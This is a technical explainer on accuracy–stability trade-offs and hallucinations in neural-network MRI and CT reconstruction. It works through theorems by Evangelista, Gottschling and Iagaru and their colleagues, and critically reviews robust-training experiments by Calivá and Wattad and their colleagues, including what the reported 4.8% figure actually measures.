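Most networks are well above the floor. To see where the excess comes from, write the output as $h=x+tg+r$, where $t$ is the strength at which the new structure appears and $r$ is the rest of the error, at right angles to $g$. The two squared errors are

$$t^2\|g\|^2+\|r\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-t)^2\|g\|^2+\|r\|^2$$

The two scores trade off only when $t$ is between 0 and 1. Reducing $r$ improves both scores, and so does reducing $t$ when it is above 1, where the network exaggerates the change.

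For example, suppose that $\|g\|=1$ and that standard training gives $t=2$ and $\|r\|^2=0.5$. The error is 4.5 if the change is noise and 1.5 if it is real. A defence that reduces $t$ to 0.8 and $\|r\|^2$ to 0.1 lowers the errors to 0.74 and 0.14, respectively. Reducing $t$ further improves robustness but makes the reconstruction of new structure less accurate.

This is one way gradient-noise injection could have improved both attack scores and scores on new structure in Guan and Davenport's tests. The floor limits the sum of two errors only when both concern the same measurements. The attacks did not imitate the tumour or the rock layer, so the floor doesn't directly limit those results in any case.

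### The trade-off lemma

Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, use two images with similar measurements to derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measure a reconstruction $H$ by its largest error on noise-free data:

$$\eta=\sup_x\|H(Ax)-x\|$$

where $x$ ranges over a set of admissible images. Their lemma states that for every admissible $x$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some disturbance $e$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

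$$\|H(Ax+e)-x\|\ge\|A^\dagger e\|-\eta$$

Here $A^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse, the matrix that plain inversion applies to the data. The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose another admissible image $x'$ whose measurements are within $\varepsilon$ of $Ax$, and set $e=A(x'-x)$.
2. The disturbed measurements $Ax+e$ now equal $Ax'$, so $H$ returns an image within $\eta$ of $x'$.
3. By the triangle inequality, that image is at least $\|x'-x\|-\eta$ away from $x$.
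4. Since $A$ loses no information, $x'-x=A^\dagger e$.

The last step requires $A$ to have full rank and at least as many measurements as pixels, so the lemma covers many deblurring problems but not accelerated MRI. The first step requires that the noise-free measurements of admissible images have no isolated points, so that a suitable $x'$ exists however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The lemma is useful when the admissible images include one that differs from $x$ in a weak direction. If $e$ is too small or lies in too strong a direction, the right-hand side is negative and the bound is trivial. Suppose again that the singular value is 0.01 and the budget is 0.05. Let $x$ be an admissible image without stripes, and let $x'$ be the same image with stripes of strength 5, also admissible. Then $\|A^\dagger e\|=0.05/0.01=5$, so a network accurate to $\eta=0.5$ has an error of at least 4.5 under this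 disturbance. For the error to stay below 1, $\eta$ would have to exceed 4, so the network would have to be badly wrong on some noise-free image.

A corollary gives a limit on stability. Evangelista and colleagues call a reconstruction stable up to some size of disturbance if no disturbance of that size or less raises the error above $\eta$ by as much as its own length. If every possible image is admissible and the smallest singular value $\sigma$ is below 1, this can hold only up to a size of

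$$\frac{2\eta\,\sigma}{1-\sigma}$$

With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\eta=0.5$, the limit is about 0.01.

If every possible image is allowed, the corollary gives no information about a linear method that shrinks the stripes even slightly. The method's error grows without limit as the stripes get stronger, so its $\eta$ is infinite. A smaller set of admissible images makes more sense for trained networks, but the bound then depends on what the set contains. If stripe strengths lie between −1 and 1, for example, two images differ by at most 2 in the stripe direction, so this argument can't show that disturbing the stripes forces an error above $2-\eta$.

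Evangelista and colleagues write that a method can't become more stable without becoming less accurate. That goes further than the lemma, which only sets a minimum error, so a network whose error is well above that minimum can become both more stable and more accurate. They also propose making networks more stable by training on target images computed by a classical regularisation method, or by running a regularising step before the network. Regularised targets lack much of the weakly recorded detail, so a network trained on them has little chance to learn it.

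### Stable networks can also add and remove details

Accelerated MRI is one of the main applications in *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020, later published in *SIAM Review*). The kernel of the measurement operator $A$ contains every change to the image that leaves the measurements exactly the same. For a 256 × 256 image and a scan that records a quarter of k-space, the kernel has 49,152 of the image's 65,536 dimensions.

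Their first theorem concerns *detail transfer*, in which a network puts a detail from one image into another that doesn't contain it. Suppose a detail $d$ is nearly invisible to the instrument, with $\|Ad\|\le\delta$. Let $L$ be the network's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can amplify a change in its input, and suppose that it reconstructs $x+d$ to within $\delta$. Then for the image $x$ without the detail, and any disturbance $e$ of length at most $\delta$,

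$$H(Ax+e)=x+d+z,\qquad\|z\|\le(1+2L)\,\delta$$

The measurements with and without the detail differ by at most $2\delta$, so the outputs differ by at most $2L\delta$. The remaining $\delta$ is the original reconstruction error.

Stripes of strength 1 change the measurements by 0.01. If a network with $L=10$ reconstructs an image with these stripes to within 0.01, it also adds them when it reconstructs the same image without stripes, with an error of at most 0.21. If $L=100$, the limit is 2.01, which is too loose to rule anything out. A network that is too stable can therefore produce false details, as can an unstable one.

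Conversely, if a stable network reconstructs a healthy knee very accurately, it will remove a weakly recorded lesion from an otherwise identical knee. This case is more relevant to unfamiliar structure because the training data contain only the healthy version.

To demonstrate the theorem, Gottschling and colleagues added two details to a brain image and trained a network to reconstruct the result from 20% of k-space. One was a Mickey Mouse figure that lay in the kernel, and the other was a thumb with a strong signal. When the network later reconstructed the brain without these details, it added the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. A CT network trained on an image containing the letters "SIAM" also added them to a clean image. The researchers had designed the details that the networks wrongly added to be nearly invisible in the measurements, so these experiments confirm the mechanism but don't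 show how often it affects real anatomy.

A second theorem deals with accuracy and stability. If a network reconstructs two images $x$ and $x'$ to within $\eta$, and their measurements differ by at most $\eta$, then near $Ax$ it must amplify some small change by at least

$$\frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\eta}$$

For images with stripes of strength 0 and 5 and $\eta=0.05$, this is a factor of 98, almost as much as the factor of 100 in plain inversion. Gottschling and colleagues reproduced the trade-off in an MRI experiment based on one by Genzel and colleagues. They trained three versions of an unrolled network on the same images, with no noise, a little noise or a lot of noise in the measurements. Training with more noise made the network more stable against attacks but less accurate on clean data.

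A further theorem guarantees that if a network has harmful disturbances of this kind, random noise will cause similar damage with non-zero probability, but it gives no minimum for that probability. The theorem also shows that Gaussian noise can cause damage with probability close to 1, but the mean of this noise need not be zero, so the mean can itself be the harmful disturbance. In one demonstration, the mean came from worst-case disturbances that the researchers had computed for a different image. In another, zero-mean noise made an MRI network remove a feature. Genzel and colleagues saw little harm from random noise, so this kind of damage may be uncommon in better-trained networks.

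Gottschling and colleagues also prove that a method with small errors on a finite set of images, even the training and test sets combined, will hallucinate on almost every other image in some larger class. But the classes in the theorem contain images that differ from the known ones by a nearly invisible detail, and the theorem doesn't establish that real knee scans form such a class.

The same gap affects the other results. They apply to trained networks only if two realistic images have nearly equal measurements, and a large kernel doesn't guarantee this, because most changes in the kernel may look nothing like anatomy. Under suitable conditions, the theorems don't apply to classical sparse methods, because no two images of the assumed kind are hard to tell apart from their measurements. High accuracy also doesn't have to mean losing small features, as Darestani and colleagues' results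 on knee pathologies show.

### Limits on hallucinations

Iagaru and colleagues try to measure how ambiguous a problem is. For a given measurement $y$, they take the set of all plausible images that could have produced it with noise of norm less than $\varepsilon$. The *diameter* of this set is the largest distance between two of its members, and the *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter over all measurements.

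The worst-case error of any method is at least half the worst-case kernel size. This limit is the worst-case counterpart of the floor on the sum of two errors. Iagaru and colleagues add an upper limit for methods that always output plausible images and are *consistent*, meaning that the output would reproduce the measurements to within the noise. The error of such a method never exceeds the full kernel size.

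Suppose stripes have strengths between −1 and 1 and the noise stays below 0.005. A measurement of 0 for the stripes then fits any strength between −0.5 and 0.5, so the diameter is 1. Every method has a worst-case error of at least 0.5, and a consistent method with plausible outputs has an error of at most 1.

Their main negative result is that small hallucinations are unavoidable for many methods. It covers methods that always return plausible images and also meet one of two conditions:

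- The output barely changes for any noise within the limit.
- The output is consistent with the data, and repeated runs on the same data give nearly the same image.

For any size below half the diameter, such a method hallucinates a detail of that size on some plausible image. This is because the method returns one image, but the set also contains another at least half a diameter away, which may be the true one.

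Iagaru and colleagues conclude that input jittering doesn't protect against hallucinations, because it makes networks more stable. The same theorem also applies to adversarial training if it produces an equally stable network with plausible outputs, and to any consistent network with a single plausible output, however it was trained. Iagaru and colleagues also acknowledge that training with noise may lower a network's accuracy enough to avoid a hallucination.

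Many real networks don't meet the theorem's requirement that outputs be plausible. If stripes of strength 1 and −1 fit the data equally well, a network trained on squared error returns their average, an image without stripes. If every real image has stripes, that output isn't plausible, so the theorem doesn't apply. A smoothed reconstruction can therefore avoid hallucinating in this formal sense and still miss structure that is present.

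The theory assumes that the true image belongs to the set of plausible images. If the training data define that set, an image of a new kind of tumour lies outside it. A method that returns only images from the set can't show the tumour, however strong its signal is.

Checking the output against the data can reveal such an omission. A reconstruction that leaves out structure $g$ no longer fits the measurements to within the noise if $\|Ag\|>2\varepsilon$. Similarly, Iagaru and colleagues prove that a consistent method can transfer a false detail $d$ only if $\|Ad\|\le2\varepsilon$. This threshold is very conservative when the noise is random. The lesion in the denoising example has a norm of 2, far below the threshold of 6.4, but ordinary noise would be very unlikely to hide it.

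The researchers also give an algorithm that estimates the diameters from a dataset. For each measurement, it finds all images in the dataset that fit it and computes the largest distance between any two of them. With suitable sampling, the estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the dataset grows. For MRI, the estimate may remain far too low, because two patients' scans will rarely agree to within the noise at every recorded frequency.

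### Training on features that the network misses

If training determines how a network interprets an ambiguous measurement, it can teach the network to keep small structures. Kaiyang Cheng and colleagues tried this in 2020 by searching for small synthetic features that disappear during MRI reconstruction, then training on them. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to real knee abnormalities.

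They call this robust training, but the target is different from that in ordinary adversarial training. In the notation used here, and with squared error for simplicity, the two searches maximise

$$\max_e\|H(y+e)-x\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_g\|H(y+Ag)-(x+g)\|^2$$

The first formula is ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the network to ignore $e$. The second is a worst-case version of the error on unfamiliar structure. Its measurements and target both contain the feature $g$, so the network learns to reproduce it. When $e=Ag$, the two formulas give the network the same input but conflicting targets.

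For each image, the search software placed 11 randomly shaped features of 10 connected pixels at random positions near the centre and kept the one that the network reconstructed worst. The training loss combined the usual error over the whole image with ten times the normalised squared error in and around the feature. Calivá and colleagues used single-coil knee scans from fastMRI to train a U-net and I-RIM, an iterative network that had won the single-coil fastMRI challenge. They trained I-RIM on features of 10 to 1,000 pixels, but trained the U-net only on 10-pixel features because it did not converge with the larger ones.

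They counted a feature as lost if its normalised squared error exceeded 0.25. The table gives the share of searches that found such a feature, along with average PSNR on the ordinary validation images:

| Network | Acceleration | Lost, standard | Lost, trained on features | PSNR, standard | PSNR, trained on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-net | 4× | 88.9% | 3.4% | 31.85 dB | 31.78 dB |
| I-RIM | 4× | 10.6% | 0.01% | 32.45 dB | 32.48 dB |
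| U-net | 8× | 93.0% | 13.4% | 29.85 dB | 29.84 dB |
| I-RIM | 8× | 91.0% | 2.9% | 30.95 dB | 30.98 dB |

The training nearly eliminated the failures at fourfold acceleration and greatly reduced them at eightfold, with almost no change in overall quality. It could not have done this if the scans contained no information about the features. As a separate check, Calivá and colleagues tested whether each feature changed the undersampled data by more than a threshold, and over 99% did. Most of the losses therefore came from what the networks had learned rather than from the kernel of $A$.

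However, the test features came from the same generator as the training features. The researchers also did not run ordinary attacks on the measurements, so the results don't show whether a network that keeps more small features is also more sensitive to noise.

### Real lesions and the 4.8% figure

For a test on real abnormalities, a radiologist marked cartilage damage, bone marrow lesions, meniscal lesions and cysts in 468 training exams and 97 validation exams. The table shows the average normalised squared error inside the marked regions. The last column is for networks trained with extra weight on real lesions instead of synthetic features.

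| Network | Acceleration | Standard | Synthetic features | Real lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-net | 4× | 0.0521 | 0.0528 | 0.0544 |
| I-RIM | 4× | 0.0465 | 0.0457 | 0.0423 |
| U-net | 8× | 0.0923 | 0.0910 | 0.0885 |
| I-RIM | 8× | 0.0709 | 0.0711 | 0.0642 |

Training on synthetic features changed the error by less than 2% in every case and slightly increased it in two. Training on real lesions reduced I-RIM's error by about 9% at both accelerations. But it didn't stop I-RIM from losing the synthetic features, which happened in 17.4% of searches at fourfold acceleration, up from 10.6%. The synthetic features apparently have little in common with real lesions.

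The paper's abstract states that robust training can reduce the rate of false negative features and gives the figure 4.8% without defining it. The figure is almost certainly the relative drop in how often a classifier missed abnormalities in small patches of the reconstructed images. On 32 × 32 patches at fourfold acceleration, the classifier missed 10.26% of abnormal patches from the standard U-net and 9.77% from the U-net trained on synthetic features, a drop of 0.49 percentage points, or 4.8% of the original rate. The next closest result is a relative drop of 4.9%, for 64 × 64 patches at eightfold acceleration.

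The 4.8% figure is therefore a relative reduction in the classifier's misses, not the share of all lesions that the network recovered. The difference is about six patches. Several of the six may show the same lesion, because the software cut them out at steps of two pixels and they overlap heavily. A statistical test found no significant difference between the classifier's results for the two networks.

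A lower classifier miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reconstruction preserves lesions better. The classifier missed 13.9% of abnormal patches in the fully sampled images, more than in either set of U-net reconstructions at fourfold acceleration. For I-RIM, training on synthetic features slightly increased the miss rate, from 5.5% to 5.9%. The radiologist who compared the images saw only slight improvements.

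Calivá and colleagues show convincingly that training can make a network preserve a chosen kind of small feature with almost no loss of image quality. Their evidence that this training helps preserve other kinds of small feature is much weaker. The real lesions in their study were also not strictly unfamiliar, because the training scans contained the same types of abnormality.

### Changing where the scanner samples

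Wattad and colleagues perturbed the forward operator instead of the measured values. They changed the sampling path, randomly or adversarially, so the measurements become $A'x$ for a different operator $A'$, while the target remains $x$. These measurements are still a correct record of the image, so the training doesn't teach the network to discard part of a real signal.

For comparison, they trained networks with Gaussian noise added to the image before the software computed measurements from it. The target was still the clean image, so this method does teach the network to remove a real change in the scanned object.

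The researchers trained the networks on fastMRI brain scans and then tested them, without retraining, on M4Raw, a collection of brain scans from low-field scanners. The table shows the change in average PSNR on M4Raw relative to standard training, for networks with a fixed sampling pattern:

| Sampling | Network | Adversarial path changes | Random path changes | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
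| Parallel lines | Transformer | +0.18 dB | +0.04 dB | −0.36 dB |
| Parallel lines | U-net | +0.10 dB | −0.46 dB | −1.50 dB |
| Radial | Transformer | −0.15 dB | +0.01 dB | −0.13 dB |
| Radial | U-net | +0.41 dB | +0.57 dB | +0.58 dB |

With parallel lines, image noise did the most harm, which fits the argument about targets. The radial U-net results contradict it, because image noise helped at least as much as either kind of path change. Each kind of path change lowered the score in one of the four cases, and two of the gains were below 0.05 dB, although Wattad and colleagues conclude that path changes consistently improved transfer to the new scanners.

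The radial U-net shows that a method can lose accuracy on familiar data and gain it on other data. Adversarial path changes lowered its fastMRI score by 0.20 dB and raised its M4Raw score by 0.41 dB. Random path changes lowered the fastMRI score by 0.37 dB and raised the M4Raw score by 0.57 dB.

Letting the network learn where to sample had a much larger effect. Without any added disturbance, the radial U-net with a learned path scored 4.4 dB higher on M4Raw than the one with a fixed path, but it was already 5.2 dB better on fastMRI. The learned path records more useful data, and most of that advantage carries over to the other scanners.

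Both datasets contain brain scans, so the experiment tests a change of scanner and not a change of anatomy.
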